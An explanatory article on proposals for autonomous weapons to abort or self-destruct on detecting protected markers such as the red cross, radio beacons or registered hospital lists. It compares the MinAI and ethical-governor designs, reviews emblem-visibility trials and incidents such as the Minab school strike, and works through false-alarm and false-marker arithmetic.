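# Calling off an autonomous weapon: human abort requests and automatic self-destruction when a protected marker is detected

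## Why a weapon might have to call off its own attack

Armed forces can strike targets hundreds of kilometres away, and the people who launch a strike often can't see the place it hits. The laws of war protect hospitals, medical vehicles, the wounded and many other people and places from attack, and some of these carry a sign of their protection, most famously the red cross. There is a small literature, much of it by military researchers, on whether a weapon that detects such a sign as it approaches could stop its own attack, or at least alert somebody who can.

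Suppose a ship launches a cruise missile at a warehouse 600 kilometres inland. The planners chose the building from satellite pictures several weeks old, and since then a medical team has moved in and painted a red cross on the roof. At 800 kilometres an hour, the missile takes 45 minutes to arrive. (These figures are assumed.) In the last seconds, a camera in the missile's nose has the roof in view, but nobody on the ship can see it. An ordinary missile would still hit the building.

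Something close to this seems to have happened on 28 February 2026, when a Tomahawk cruise missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A US military inquiry found that officers had drawn up the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to The Irish Times' *US at fault in strike on school in Iran, preliminary inquiry says* (2026). Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* gave a similar account from two unnamed sources. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door, but a fence had separated them since some time between 2013 and 2016, and satellite images showed three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. Iranian officials put the dead at 175 or more, most of them children. The strikes also hit a public health clinic, which had been behind its own wall since about 2024, according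 to NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

Those findings were still preliminary when all three reports appeared on 11 March 2026. None of the reports mentions a red cross or any other emblem on either building, so a detector that looked only for emblems might have found nothing there. Minab is therefore good evidence that outdated information can send a precise weapon to the wrong place, but weaker evidence that detecting a protected marker would prevent such a strike.

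### Autonomous weapons, markers and the duty to stop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This paraphrases the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025. Once the weapon is on, its sensors search for something that fits a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and a match triggers the strike. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. Mines work this way, as do some loitering munitions (armed drones that circle an area until a target appears) and the close-in guns that defend ships against incoming missiles.

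By this definition, the missile in the example is not an autonomous weapon system, because a person chose the building and the ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target. But whether a missile is flying to fixed coordinates or a munition is searching for tanks, there may be no person watching the target when the weapon arrives. The proposals for addressing this problem cover both kinds of weapon.

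Human involvement is usually described in terms of a loop. A human in the loop must approve the attack, while a human on the loop watches the weapon act by itself and can stop it. The ICRC reports that human operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapon systems in real time and can intervene, which puts them on the loop. A munition over a distant town is much harder to supervise than these systems, many of which are stationary and most of which operate where there are no civilians.

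The First Geneva Convention of 1864 made the red cross a protective emblem to help wounded soldiers. Treaty law now recognises four such emblems: the red cross, the red crescent, the red crystal, and the red lion and sun, which no state uses any more. A protected marker is any of these emblems or any other sign that attackers must spare a person, place or vehicle, such as a radio beacon or a hospital's position on a list. Markers can be passive, like paint on a roof, which the weapon must see for itself, or active, meaning that the protected party sends out a signal.

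According to the ICRC's summary of international humanitarian law, attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective. In the example, the attackers may not know this because only the missile has a view of the roof.

### Three kinds of abort

Discussions of "aborting" an attack tend to treat three different events as one. One of these is an abort command, a person's order to a weapon to end its attack. The person gives the order after learning something, perhaps from an aid agency's phone call or a new satellite picture, and the weapon only has to carry it out.

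When the weapon's software detects a possible marker, it sends a person an abort request, which is a request to decide whether to end the attack. Because the decision depends on the person's answer, the designers also need a silence rule, which sets what the weapon does if no answer arrives in time.

In an automatic abort, the weapon ends its attack without human approval. Self-destruction, sometimes called autonomous disintegration, means the weapon destroys itself in the process. Self-deactivation means it becomes unable to explode but stays physically intact.

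One weapon could offer all three kinds of abort, which is probably why people confuse them, but each has different requirements. A command needs a working radio link and a person who already knows about the hospital. In the example there is no such person, so the abort button on the ship would go unused. A request needs a link in both directions and enough time for somebody to look at the evidence and reply. An automatic abort can work without either, at least if the weapon carries everything it needs to recognise the marker, but the decision then depends entirely on the detector. So a missile that its operator can call off in flight may still have no means of alerting that operator to a red cross.

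### MinAI and the ethical governor

The simplest version of the automatic abort comes from Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*. Jai Galliott is a former Australian navy officer who works on the ethics of military technology, and Jason Scholz was chief scientist of an Australian defence research centre. They opposed the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, arguing that a complete ban on AI in weapons would also rule out AI used only to prevent wrongful strikes. They saw no good reason why a missile's seeker could not identify a Red Cross symbol and abort an ordered strike.

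This function is called MinAI, for "minimally-just" AI. People choose the target through the normal military process and give it to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, software checks sensor data from around the target against a short, hard-coded list of protected symbols, protected locations, signs of surrender (including beacons), and people who are hors de combat, the legal term for out of the fight. If it detects anything on the list, the weapon does not carry out the order and switches to a failsafe behaviour, and the system logs the event for later review. Otherwise, the strike goes ahead. MinAI can only suppress an attack that a human has ordered, not pick a target or start an attack.

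MinAI responds only to the *unexpected* presence of something protected. If the planners already know about a red cross on the building and have decided that the strike is lawful anyway, the marker does not stop the attack. Galliott and Scholz include this condition as part of their answer to enemies who put up false markers, meaning protective signs on things that are not entitled to them. The condition also limits the function to catching facts that the people who ordered the strike did not have. But somebody has to load the expected markers into the weapon before launch, and the article does not describe how. A careless entry at that stage would switch the protection off.

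Galliott and Scholz contrast MinAI with a much more ambitious design, the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. It is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within safe limits. They treat it as the most advanced prototype of what they call MaxAI, or maximally-just AI. Arkin and his colleagues built it in simulation, with funding from the US Army Research Office, for robots that generate lethal actions themselves. Whenever the robot's control software generates a lethal action, the governor intercepts it and runs it through a series of checks.

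The governor first turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for example that the target is close to a cultural landmark. It then tests these statements against a set of prohibitions, which Arkin's group drew from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement (a force's own orders about when it may fire). Any prohibition that applies blocks the shot. If none applies, the robot still holds its fire unless there is an obligation, meaning a rule that requires force in this situation. The governor then checks proportionality. It starts with the most effective weapon available, searches the possible firing positions for the one with the least expected destruction, and moves down to a less effective weapon if the harm is still too great for the military importance of the target. When the governor blocks a shot, it reports the reason so that the robot or a commander can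 plan again.

Reduced to conditions, the two designs look like this:

- Ethical governor: fire only if no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies, and the expected harm is proportionate.
- MinAI: carry out the human order unless a protected marker is present that nobody expected.

Arkin's robot holds its fire unless it has grounds to shoot, whereas a MinAI weapon attacks unless it has grounds to stop, because a person has already told it to attack. This difference is the strongest point in Galliott and Scholz's favour. If MinAI misses a marker, the people in the building are no worse off than they would have been under an ordinary missile, as long as planners have not grown careless because the function exists. But an error in the reasoning of Arkin's governor could release a shot that no human ordered. Galliott and Scholz warn of "actively introducing fatal errors", especially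 when the machine has to weigh several conflicting interests.

Their other arguments are more mixed. They doubt that small, disposable weapons can carry the computing power MaxAI would need, they point out that neural networks are hard to question or explain, and they worry that operators who rely on a machine for difficult decisions will lose the skill of making them. Some of this rests on the limits of AI in 2018 and is now dated, but the difference in authority between the two designs remains.

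MinAI covers fewer situations than Arkin's governor is meant to. Galliott and Scholz open their case with several tragedies, including a guided bomb that hits a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. The narrow version of MinAI would not have stopped that bomb, because a passenger train carries no emblem, shows no sign of surrender and appears on no list of protected locations. Stopping it takes a judgement about civilians near a lawful target, the kind Arkin wanted his governor to make. Even some items on the MinAI list are hard to recognise, such as surrender, which is a behaviour rather than a fixed shape like a red cross. Galliott and Scholz admit that their constraints range widely in difficulty. Arkin's design openly assumes that machines will learn to tell targets apart accurately, and MinAI relies on a weaker version of that assumption.

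It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted the governor. Arkin told Hyman, who was writing for *Communications of the ACM*, that he did not know whether the US Defense Department meant to use it.

### Disintegrate, or ask

Researchers at the German armed forces' university and staff college in Hamburg approached the same problem by trying to improve the emblem. A painted cross works only in visible light, so a weapon that steers by radar or heat may never detect it. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed markers that many kinds of sensor can detect, together with software that recognises people who are wounded or surrendering. The *International Review of the Red Cross* published a longer version, *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024). The German defence ministry funded the work. A more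 visible emblem helps only if the weapon reacts to it, so both versions also propose what the weapon should do, though their wording varies considerably from passage to passage.

| Passage | What the weapon does on recognising protection |
|---|---|
| 2023 preprint, abstract | "disintegrate autonomously or request an abort via human-in-the-loop" |
| 2023 preprint, on camera images | asks an operator for an abort, or "abort automatically and disarm" |
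| 2024 journal, abstract | "react accordingly" |
| 2024 journal, main proposal | "discontinue their operation or request an abort through human intervention" |
| 2024 journal, procedure for fixed sites | stops the attack and steers out of the protected zone |
| 2024 journal, example of a missile | "disintegrate on its own" |
| 2024 journal, example of a drone | asks for confirmation, or refuses to use its weapons |

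Hinck and colleagues kept the idea of self-destruction in the full text of their paper, though the journal abstract doesn't mention it. They replaced "disintegrate" with "discontinue" in the main statement of the proposal without giving a reason, but they still include a missile that disintegrates as an example of what such a system could do. "Discontinue" is a broader word that could describe a missile that blows itself up, one that disarms and falls, or one that turns away.

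Missiles and drones have the same roles in both versions. A fully autonomous missile comes down far from its launch point, where the operators may be unable to check for non-combatants, so it acts by itself. A drone often still has an operator in contact, so it can send a query or withhold its payload. This reasoning is sound, but the type of weapon is only a rough guide to whether an abort request is possible, which depends on having a connection and some time. Hinck and colleagues themselves write that most cruise missiles have a two-way communication channel, and a drone can lose its link.

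They also suggest two possible roles for a person. Someone could step in only when the case is unclear, such as when the weapon cannot reach the database of protected sites, or a person could always take part in the decision to abort. "Human in the loop" normally means that a person must approve an attack, but under the second suggestion the person would approve ending one. A drone could circle while it waits for that approval, but a missile in its final dive would continue its attack. Hinck and colleagues seem to assume that the weapon can wait. In their discussion of misuse, they expect a human check to halt the attack until somebody makes a final decision, and they point out that the defenders could use the pause to shoot the weapon down.

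Galliott and Scholz's design, by contrast, includes no query. People exercise judgement before launch and again afterwards, when someone reads the log. Neither they nor Hinck and colleagues report a trial of a weapon with any of these features, so both proposals remain arguments about design. A weakness of both is that the attacker must install the software in its own weapons, and Hinck and colleagues concede that a state could ignore the emblem or add an override.

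Both designs follow the same steps. The weapon's sensors have to detect the marker. Then the software, or a person looking at what the weapon transmits, has to judge whether the marker is real and whether the place is entitled to it. Next, the weapon either sends a human an abort request or aborts on its own. Finally, the attack has to end physically, with a live warhead over or near a town. For the missile in the example, all of this must happen between the moment when its camera and software can make out the cross on the roof and the last moment at which an abort still spares the building. That interval is the abort window, and most of the 45-minute flight lies outside it.

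## How a weapon could recognise a protected marker

The abort window opens when the weapon recognises the marker, so the time available to abort depends on what its sensors can detect and from how far away. Some weapons carry sensors that could not detect a red cross at any distance. The SMArt 155, an artillery shell that searches for targets by itself, scans the ground within about 150 metres using infrared, radar and a radiometer, which measures natural microwave radiation. It attacks when an object matches at least two of three criteria, which Hinck and colleagues list as shape, material and temperature. Paint colour is not one of the criteria. Armies often use the same model of armoured vehicle to carry troops and to evacuate the wounded, so an ambulance could match all three.

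A marker is useful only if it changes something the sensor measures. Paint changes the colour of reflected light, special tape changes how warm a surface looks, and a transmitter adds a radio signal. Putting a hospital on a list changes nothing at the site, so it works only if somebody has loaded the list into the weapon or given it to the weapon's planners.

### Painted and flown emblems

The most detailed measurements of how far away people can recognise the ICRC's emblem come from tests it ran between June 1989 and April 1990, with help from the Swiss armed forces and a British lifeboat charity. Cauderay (1990) reported the results in *Visibility of the distinctive emblem on medical establishments, units, and transports*. The daytime observers mostly used the naked eye.

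| Emblem | Observed from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross flag, 10 m across | Aircraft | No longer visible at 5,000 m |
| Red cross flag, 5 m across | Aircraft | No longer recognisable at 3,000 m |
| Red crescent flag, 3 m across, on a sloping roof | Aircraft | Barely discernible at 2,000 m |
| Red cross, 1 m across, on an ambulance | Aircraft | Not visible at 1,000 m, the closest distance flown |
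| Red cross, 2 m across, on a lifeboat | Air and sea level | Recognisable to about 700 m, not beyond 900 m |
| Emblems more than 1 m across | Ground | Still recognisable at 400 m, the limit of the site |
| Armbands, tabards and helmets | Ground | Recognisable with certainty only at 100 m |

The first four results come from a fair morning with light haze, and Cauderay estimated that conditions are this good on only 20% of days. Rain and overcast skies sharply reduced recognition distances at sea. Red crescents were much harder to recognise than red crosses of the same size. Fluorescent stickers were hardly recognisable even at about 100 metres in daytime photographs taken from a low-flying aircraft.

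*Hiding the emblem* describes a much earlier trial with a similar result. In Ethiopia in 1936, a Red Cross pilot named von Rosen could easily see a large flag from 2,200 metres up, but emblems of a metre or less were invisible from 200 metres. An emblem sized for an ambulance door is therefore nearly useless against attack from the air.

The viewing angle also matters. Cauderay's observers looked down at about 20 degrees below horizontal, which he considered normal for real operations. At that angle, a flat emblem on a roof appears about a third of its true depth, since the sine of 20 degrees is 0.34. That probably explains why the observers did somewhat better from directly overhead. The emblem would look just as foreshortened from a missile approaching low, and less so from one diving steeply.

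A camera with a long lens could recognise the emblem from beyond these distances, and a cheap seeker might have to be closer. Suppose, for illustration, that a missile's camera produces an image 1,000 pixels wide and has a 20-degree field of view. At 3 kilometres each pixel spans about a metre of ground, so the 5-metre flag is about 5 pixels wide and, at the shallow angle, less than 2 pixels high. No software could reliably distinguish a cross from a skylight at that resolution. At 1 kilometre the flag fills about 14 by 5 pixels, which might be enough, but the missile is then less than five seconds from the roof. A lens with a narrower field of view would put more pixels on the emblem but cover less ground. That would suit a missile heading for a known building, but not a munition searching a whole district.

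Even with enough pixels, recognition from the air can be erratic. *Towards Robust Deep Learning-based Rumex Obtusifolius Detection from Drone Images* (2026) compared several models for detecting broad-leaved dock, a weed, in pictures from 14 drone flights. The best model had a median precision (the share of detections that were correct) of 0.82 and a median recall (the share of real plants detected) of 0.87. But its precision ranged from 0.04 to 1.00, and its recall from 0.44 to 1.0. Two flights at a single site, Herrenpuent, gave precisions of 1.00 and 0.06.

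These levels do not carry over to emblems, because a red cross on a white square stands out far better than a green weed in a green field. The variation between flights is more relevant, because a detector with a good average can fail almost completely over one place on one day, and a missile makes only one flight. Pedestrian crossings are a closer match to emblems, since they are standard patterns of paint on a flat surface. *CrosswalkNet* (Bhuyan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a deep-learning detector for crossings in aerial images. But crossings lie on roads, which narrows the search, while an emblem may be on a roof, a tent or a lawn, with rubble or smoke over part of it.

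### Emblems at night

Armies observe at night mainly with image intensifiers, which amplify faint light thousands of times, and thermal cameras, which form a picture from the heat objects give off. An emblem that shows up well in one can be invisible in the other.

Cauderay's team tried both on a dark, rainy evening, using metre-wide boards with crosses and crescents in different paints and materials. Through the intensifiers, observers could recognise most of the boards at up to 200 metres, but the material made a large difference. At 50 metres, the painted crosses on one ambulance were perfectly clear, but a fluorescent sticker on another was still invisible. One board with a fluorescent cross looked like a blank, shiny white surface.

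The thermal camera showed no crosses or crescents, even at 50 metres. It did show the boards. Engine heat masked the crosses on the vehicles. The team then parked two vehicles nearby and tried to warm the boards with their headlights, but this produced a bright spot and no cross.

*Making the distinctive emblem visible to thermal imaging cameras* (Loye, 1997) explains why thermal cameras cannot pick out the cross on an ordinary emblem. They register differences in temperature, and the emblem's red and white parts are equally warm. The ICRC's remedy was adhesive tape that reflects heat strongly, which makes the cross appear to have a different temperature from its background. The tape works best when it faces the sky, presumably because the sky it reflects is much colder than the ground.

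In November 1995 the ICRC laid four flags with crosses of thermal tape on a roof, from 2 to 10 metres across, and a Swiss army aircraft filmed them by day and by night. Loye called the results very encouraging, though size again mattered and a film of dew dulled the crosses overnight. Results were worse in an earlier trial at sea, where the crosses on a lifeboat measured only 1.3 square metres and continuous rain, thick cloud and the uniform temperature of the water made them difficult to identify. Thermal tape can therefore make a cross recognisable at night, but not reliably, and only at hospitals that have the tape.

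### The World Central Kitchen strike

On the night of 1 April 2024, Israeli forces struck three vehicles belonging to the food aid charity World Central Kitchen on the coast road in Gaza, killing seven people in about four minutes. The charity had put its logo on the roofs, and CNN (2024) described a hole straight through one of the marked roofs. Herzi Halevi, Israel's chief of staff, called the strike a misidentification at night in very complex conditions.

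The day after the strike, Bellingcat's *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers Bears Hallmarks of Israeli Precision* (2024) judged that the logo had probably been visible from above, depending on the optics in use. The Israeli military's own inquiry found that the drone operators could not see the logo stickers in the dark. Both accounts could be true, because a logo that a daylight camera shows clearly can be invisible at night. If the operators were using a thermal camera, a printed sticker would have failed for the same reason as the crosses in the Swiss tests, but that is conjecture. The inquiry was also not independent, since the Israeli military carried out the strike. Australia, which lost a citizen, appointed a special adviser who watched 90 minutes of unedited drone footage. The Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response*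 (2024) repeats the inquiry's finding.

Besides using stickers, the charity had given the Israeli authorities a list of its vehicles, photographs of its staff and a planned route, but these details never reached the drone operator or the brigade that ordered the strike. The operator had watched a locally hired guard fire into the air from an aid truck, and the brigade's officers took this for a Hamas hijacking. An operator later mistook something that a charity worker put into a car for a gun.

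An automatic detector for the red cross, red crescent and red crystal would have missed the charity's logo even at noon, because the logo is none of those emblems. A taped marking might have shown up where the sticker did not, and a radio tag might have worked in the dark, but only if the drone carried equipment to detect them. The simplest remedy was probably to pass on the list, which already existed.

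### Lights and radio signals

Lawyers and engineers recognised decades ago that painted emblems have limits. Annex I to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the rules for other signals. States later amended the annex. The original text, in the ICRC's *Annex I (to the Protocol I)* (1977), sets no minimum size for an emblem, which should be "as large as appropriate under the circumstances". It also allows lighting and materials that technical sensors can recognise, which covers thermal tape. A complete detector would also have to recognise two other signs defined in the annex: a blue triangle on orange for civil defence, and three bright orange circles for installations containing dangerous forces.

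All the signals in the annex are optional. The simplest is a blue light on medical aircraft that flashes 60 to 100 times a minute. Cauderay's team put one on a helicopter and watched it from an airfield control tower. By day, the light first became visible at 2 kilometres on some flights, but nobody could recognise it beyond 1.5 kilometres. At dusk and at night, it was identifiable at up to 10 kilometres. International aviation guidance recommends a range of three nautical miles, about 5.5 kilometres, which the light met at night but fell far short of by day. The light also looked white from far away, so a camera might identify it better by its flash rate than by its colour.

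The radio signal is a message, spoken or telegraphed in English, that gives a medical transport's call sign and position, the number and type of its vehicles, its route and its expected times. It can be received from much further away than a painted cross can be seen, but it suits a human listener. A missile would need a receiver on the right frequency and software to interpret the message, and it might miss the message by arriving between two transmissions.

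Secondary surveillance radar suits machines better. A radar station sends a signal, and a transponder on the aircraft automatically replies with a code. States can reserve a code for medical aircraft. Warring parties may set up a similar system for ambulances and ships, but only by special agreement. For hospital buildings, the annex provides little that a machine could read besides a large, well-lit emblem.

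### Beacons, tags and lists

Hinck and colleagues' cross-frequency emblem is meant to fill that gap with transmitters. They give rough range estimates of 1 to 100 kilometres for microwave signals and about 1,000 kilometres for the L-band, which military aircraft use to identify one another. Their estimates for radio tags run from metres to kilometres, and for passive signs such as a painted cross they give about 100 metres. They warn that weather, antennas and transmitter power can change these values considerably.

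Some of the range estimates are doubtful. A hundred metres is about right for an armband but much too short for the large flags in Cauderay's tests. The figure of 1,000 kilometres is too long, because signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the earth blocks them. A common approximation puts the radio horizon, in kilometres, at 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two antenna heights in metres. This limits low-flying cruise missiles most, and they are the weapons that most need early warning. For a missile flying at 50 metres and a beacon on a 10-metre mast (assumed heights), the limit is about 42 kilometres, and hills would shorten it. A drone at 10,000 metres could pick up the same beacon from more than 400 kilometres if the transmitter were powerful enough.

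Even 42 kilometres is over ten times the distance at which a good observer loses sight of a 5-metre flag, and a beacon works in darkness and smoke. It stops working when the hospital's power fails, when blast damages the antenna, or when other transmitters drown out its signal, by accident or on purpose. It also reveals its location. That is usually acceptable for a hospital but may not be for an ambulance near the front, and Hinck and colleagues advise mobile units to use only short-range emitters or visible emblems.

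Tags use radio-frequency identification (RFID), the technology behind many access cards. A reader sends a radio signal, and the tag replies with an identification number and other stored data. Passive tags draw their power from the reader's signal. Active tags have a battery and ranges from a few metres to several kilometres. Walls can block tag signals, phone and Wi-Fi signals interfere with them, and replies from many tags at once can garble each other unless a protocol staggers them.

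The layout of a field hospital could itself serve as the marker. Some cruise missiles navigate by terrain contour matching, in which a radar altimeter measures the height of the ground and a computer compares the profile with a stored map. Hinck and colleagues suggest arranging the hospital's tents or containers in a cross of specific dimensions, which the missile could match against a database of objects it must not attack. The cross would need neither electricity nor daylight to work. But an altimeter measures what lies below the missile, so the missile would have to fly over the hospital to detect it, and a missile aimed at the hospital might not be above it until the attack was almost over.

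If protected sites are listed by their coordinates, the weapon doesn't need to sense a marker. Planners, or software in the weapon, compare the target's position with the list, which works at any distance and in any weather. The list takes up little memory, so a weapon could carry a copy and work without a radio link, but the copy starts to go out of date once it is loaded. Lists also have a poor record in practice. Hinck and colleagues cite hospitals in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and al-Atareb, Syria, that attackers hit even though they had the coordinates. The 2015 US air strike on the Kunduz hospital killed 42 people. Vehicles are even harder to list because they may leave their agreed route, as World Central Kitchen's aid convoy did, although the Israeli inquiry concluded that this did not influence the strike on the convoy.

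### From the beacon to the withdrawal

For hospitals and other fixed sites, Hinck and colleagues combine these methods into a sequence:

1. The hospital constantly broadcasts a radar signal containing its position and a secure code, and the weapon receives it. This fails if the beacon is damaged, blocked or below the horizon, or if the weapon has no suitable receiver.
2. The weapon works out its own position relative to the hospital by satellite navigation. For that it needs signals from at least four satellites. Many cruise missiles also have inertial navigation, which measures their own movements and can fill a gap, but its errors grow with time.
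3. The weapon queries a database to find out whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine. This takes a working link, and a field hospital that moved in yesterday may not be registered yet.
4. The weapon sends a radio signal to a tag at the hospital and waits for the reply. Walls, interference or a dead battery can stop it.
5. The weapon ends its attack and steers out of the protected zone, if it still has the speed, height and distance to do so.

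In the preprint version of the paper, the broadcast had no code. The weapon would work out the hospital's position from the radar signal and then look that position up. Hinck and colleagues later added the code, which makes it harder to pass off any transmitter at a registered address as the hospital's own.

Hinck and colleagues recommend several signals partly for redundancy, so that one can stand in for another in bad weather. But the sequence uses them as successive conditions, so each one adds a way for recognition to fail. Suppose each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others (an assumed figure, and an optimistic one in a war). All five steps would then succeed in only about 77% of approaches. If the weapon accepted confirmation from either the database or the tag, the figure would rise to about 86%, but a deceiver would have one fewer check to beat.

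The order of the steps creates another problem. The weapon may receive the beacon's signal from tens of kilometres away, but it continues the attack until the tag responds. A tag may have a range of only a few hundred metres, so much of the early warning is lost. Hinck and colleagues would bring in a human for unclear cases, but this requires a link to the operator at a moment when the link to the database may already have failed. It seems more sensible to begin the abort at the third step and use the tag only to settle doubtful cases when there is still time.

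### The ICRC's digital emblem

The ICRC is already developing a system of registered, verifiable emblems, called the "digital emblem". It marks computer systems, such as a hospital's servers or an aid organisation's network, so that military hackers can tell that the law protects them. It is not a beacon that missiles could detect. According to the ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*, the organisation has studied the idea with research institutions since 2020 and chose a design called the Authentic Digital Emblem, or ADEM.

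The technical work is going on at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards. An IETF draft specification for ADEM describes an emblem for "network-connected infrastructure". Under the charter of the IETF's *Digital Emblems (diem)* working group, the first version would let someone find and check an emblem through the Domain Name System, the directory that translates names such as a hospital's web address into network addresses.

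The standard was still unfinished in July 2026. The charter requires the group to complete a list of uses and requirements, then an overall architecture, and only then the protocol itself. Its timetable set the final call for comments on the requirements for November 2025, but Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues were still revising the requirements document, *Digital Emblems* (2026), on 6 July 2026. Three days later the ICRC launched a second phase of the Digital Emblem Project in Geneva, according to the Order of Malta's *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II* (2026). A related technical report at the International Telecommunication Union, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, has a target date of January 2028.

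The ICRC and states are also still discussing how the digital emblem should be brought into humanitarian law. The ICRC's *IHLs lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (2026) lists a resolution of the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which encouraged further work, as one of the project's milestones.

None of this would help the missile in the example, which has a camera pointed at a roof and no web address to look up. A hospital could mark all its servers, and an approaching weapon's sensors would still not detect the markers. Some of the methods could carry over to a beacon, which would also need digital certificates to be trustworthy. Linker and colleagues also define digital emblems broadly, as a way for an asset to signal that it deserves protection. Later versions might therefore work outside computer networks, though this is not yet a plan to equip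 weapons.

### People without a marker

Most people the law protects carry no marker. A soldier who is wounded or has surrendered is protected because of his condition, which the weapon would have to recognise from images alone. Hinck and colleagues propose adapting pose estimation, in which software analyses a person's posture. Developers would train the software on pictures of people fighting, lurking, lying injured or taking no part, half from daylight cameras and half from infrared. The pictures could come from films, video games and videos of recent wars.

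Hinck and colleagues reproduce stills from drone footage, taken just before the drones dropped explosives. Some show wounded men, stretcher-bearers and a soldier giving first aid, while others show soldiers hiding in ambush. The stills show why posture is a weak sign, since a man lying motionless in a ditch may be dying or waiting to fire. Hinck and colleagues accept that context matters and that nobody can write all of it down as rules, so they want large amounts of training data. Surrender is even harder to recognise, because a single frame may show the dropped rifle but not the raised hands.

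With the camera assumed earlier, a person lying on the ground would appear about 5 pixels long at a kilometre and about 25 pixels long at 200 metres. Pose estimation therefore suits a drone hovering overhead much better than a missile, which would cover the last 200 metres in under a second. Small weapons also carry little computing power, as Hinck and colleagues point out, so the software would have to be efficient as well as accurate.

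Their alternative for people and small medical teams is to mark weapons instead of those who need protection. Every handheld weapon would carry an active radio tag, and an attacking weapon would read the tags before it fired. Anyone without a tag would count as protected. The scheme's great attraction is that a farmer, a medic or a child would need no emblem, battery or knowledge of it. Faults would also have a different effect, because a broken tag would give a rifle's owner protection he is not entitled to, whereas a hospital whose beacon breaks loses its protection.

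A tag shows that a weapon is present, but not whether the person beside it is still fighting. A wounded soldier lying on his rifle would register as a target. So would a civil defence worker with a pistol, even though Annex I allows for the possibility that such workers carry light weapons. Hinck and colleagues suggest that software could identify the wounded and the surrendering from the movements of their tags, citing a system that detected unusual behaviour among elderly people at home. But a battlefield is very different from a home, and a soldier lying still in ambush moves as little as an unconscious one.

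The larger obstacle is political. Every manufacturer would have to fit rifles with tags on an agreed frequency, and every army would have to add tags to the rifles it already owns. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could use the tags to locate troops, but they doubt that this would add much to existing methods of tracking. They say less about an army that leaves its rifles untagged. If only one side complied, weapons built to this rule could attack only that side's soldiers.

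## False alarms and false markers

Few attacks head for a protected site by mistake, so even a good detector would raise most of its alarms over ordinary military targets. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 attacks, ten of which are heading for protected sites by mistake. Suppose also that its weapons recognise 95% of real markers and raise a false alarm in 1% of attacks on unmarked targets. On average, the weapons would detect 9.5 of the ten sites and raise about 100 false alarms over the other 9,990 targets. Only 8.7% of the roughly 109 alarms would be real.

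The same arithmetic applies when doctors screen a whole population for a rare disease. Even if the test is accurate, healthy people outnumber the sick so heavily that a small error rate among them can produce more false positives than true ones.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per attack is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because a weapon's camera takes many pictures as it approaches. If the software examines ten images and a single detection raises the alarm, the rate per image has to be about 0.1%, assuming the errors are independent. The errors are probably correlated, since an odd-looking skylight would tend to cause the same mistake in several images in a row, so the rate per image can be somewhat higher.

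If the weapons send abort requests, about eleven of every twelve will be false. After fifty false alarms, an operator might not look closely at the next request, even though it could be about the hospital.

An automatic abort doesn't depend on an operator whose trust can wear out, so it makes more sense to count lost weapons than false alarms. The army loses about 100 weapons, or 1% of those it sends against lawful targets, and spares nine or ten protected sites. A false alarm usually just destroys one weapon and delays the attack, since the army can attack again, whereas a weapon that fails to detect a marker can kill a ward full of patients. An army that already accepts occasional engine and fuse failures might well accept losing another 1%, although a second attack may come too late if the target is a mobile launcher about to fire.

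This assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the weapons. If the enemy puts false markers on 5% of its military targets, or about 500 of them, and the weapons recognise these as often as real ones, the number of alarms rises to about 579, of which 1.6% are real. The table shows how the results change with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Alarms | Share that are real | Lawful attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
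| No false markers | 109 | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| No false markers, false-alarm rate of 0.1% | 19 | 49% | 0.1% |
| False markers on 5% of military targets | 579 | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, but no false alarms on unmarked targets | 484 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| False markers on 50% of military targets | 4,805 | 0.2% | 48% |

Better engineering greatly reduces false alarms but helps very little against false markers, because a detector that reports a red cross on the roof of an ammunition store has worked correctly. The enemy also decides how many false markers to put up and where, and would presumably start with the targets it most wants to keep. If the first ones worked, it would have good reason to add more.

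### Why an automatic abort invites misuse

People misused the painted emblem long before anyone proposed software that reacts to it. For this history, Hinck and colleagues cite *The Emblem that Cried Wolf*, a 2009 article by Baptiste Rolle and Edith Lafontaine about an ICRC study of how people use the emblems. Civilian organisations sometimes display the emblem in good faith where it doesn't belong, and forces sometimes use it to hide military targets. Photographs and witnesses can document such cases, which can lead to a public backlash. Misuse can also make fighters less willing to respect the emblem, which harms the hospitals that display it properly.

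Hinck and colleagues expect the temptation to cheat to be greater with a signal that stops weapons automatically. In their 2023 preprint, they argue that a human looking at a red cross could most likely still tell a real hospital from a fake one. A virtual emblem that disables or at least halts a weapon would be more useful to a cheat. They add in the journal version that misuse would be harder to document, because people can't see or photograph a radio signal. A drone might turn away from a target without its operators ever learning why, and even if they did, they might be unable to establish whether the site was entitled to protection.

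The argument about usefulness is convincing, but it has little to do with radio. Someone who paints a cross on an ammunition store today has to deceive a person, who may notice the trucks coming and going. If the weapon aborts automatically, the software only has to detect the cross. Any marker that triggers an automatic abort is therefore tempting to misuse, including the painted cross in Galliott and Scholz's design. The argument about documentation is weaker. If someone is there with a receiver to record the signal, a recording that contains an identifying code might be better evidence than a photograph.

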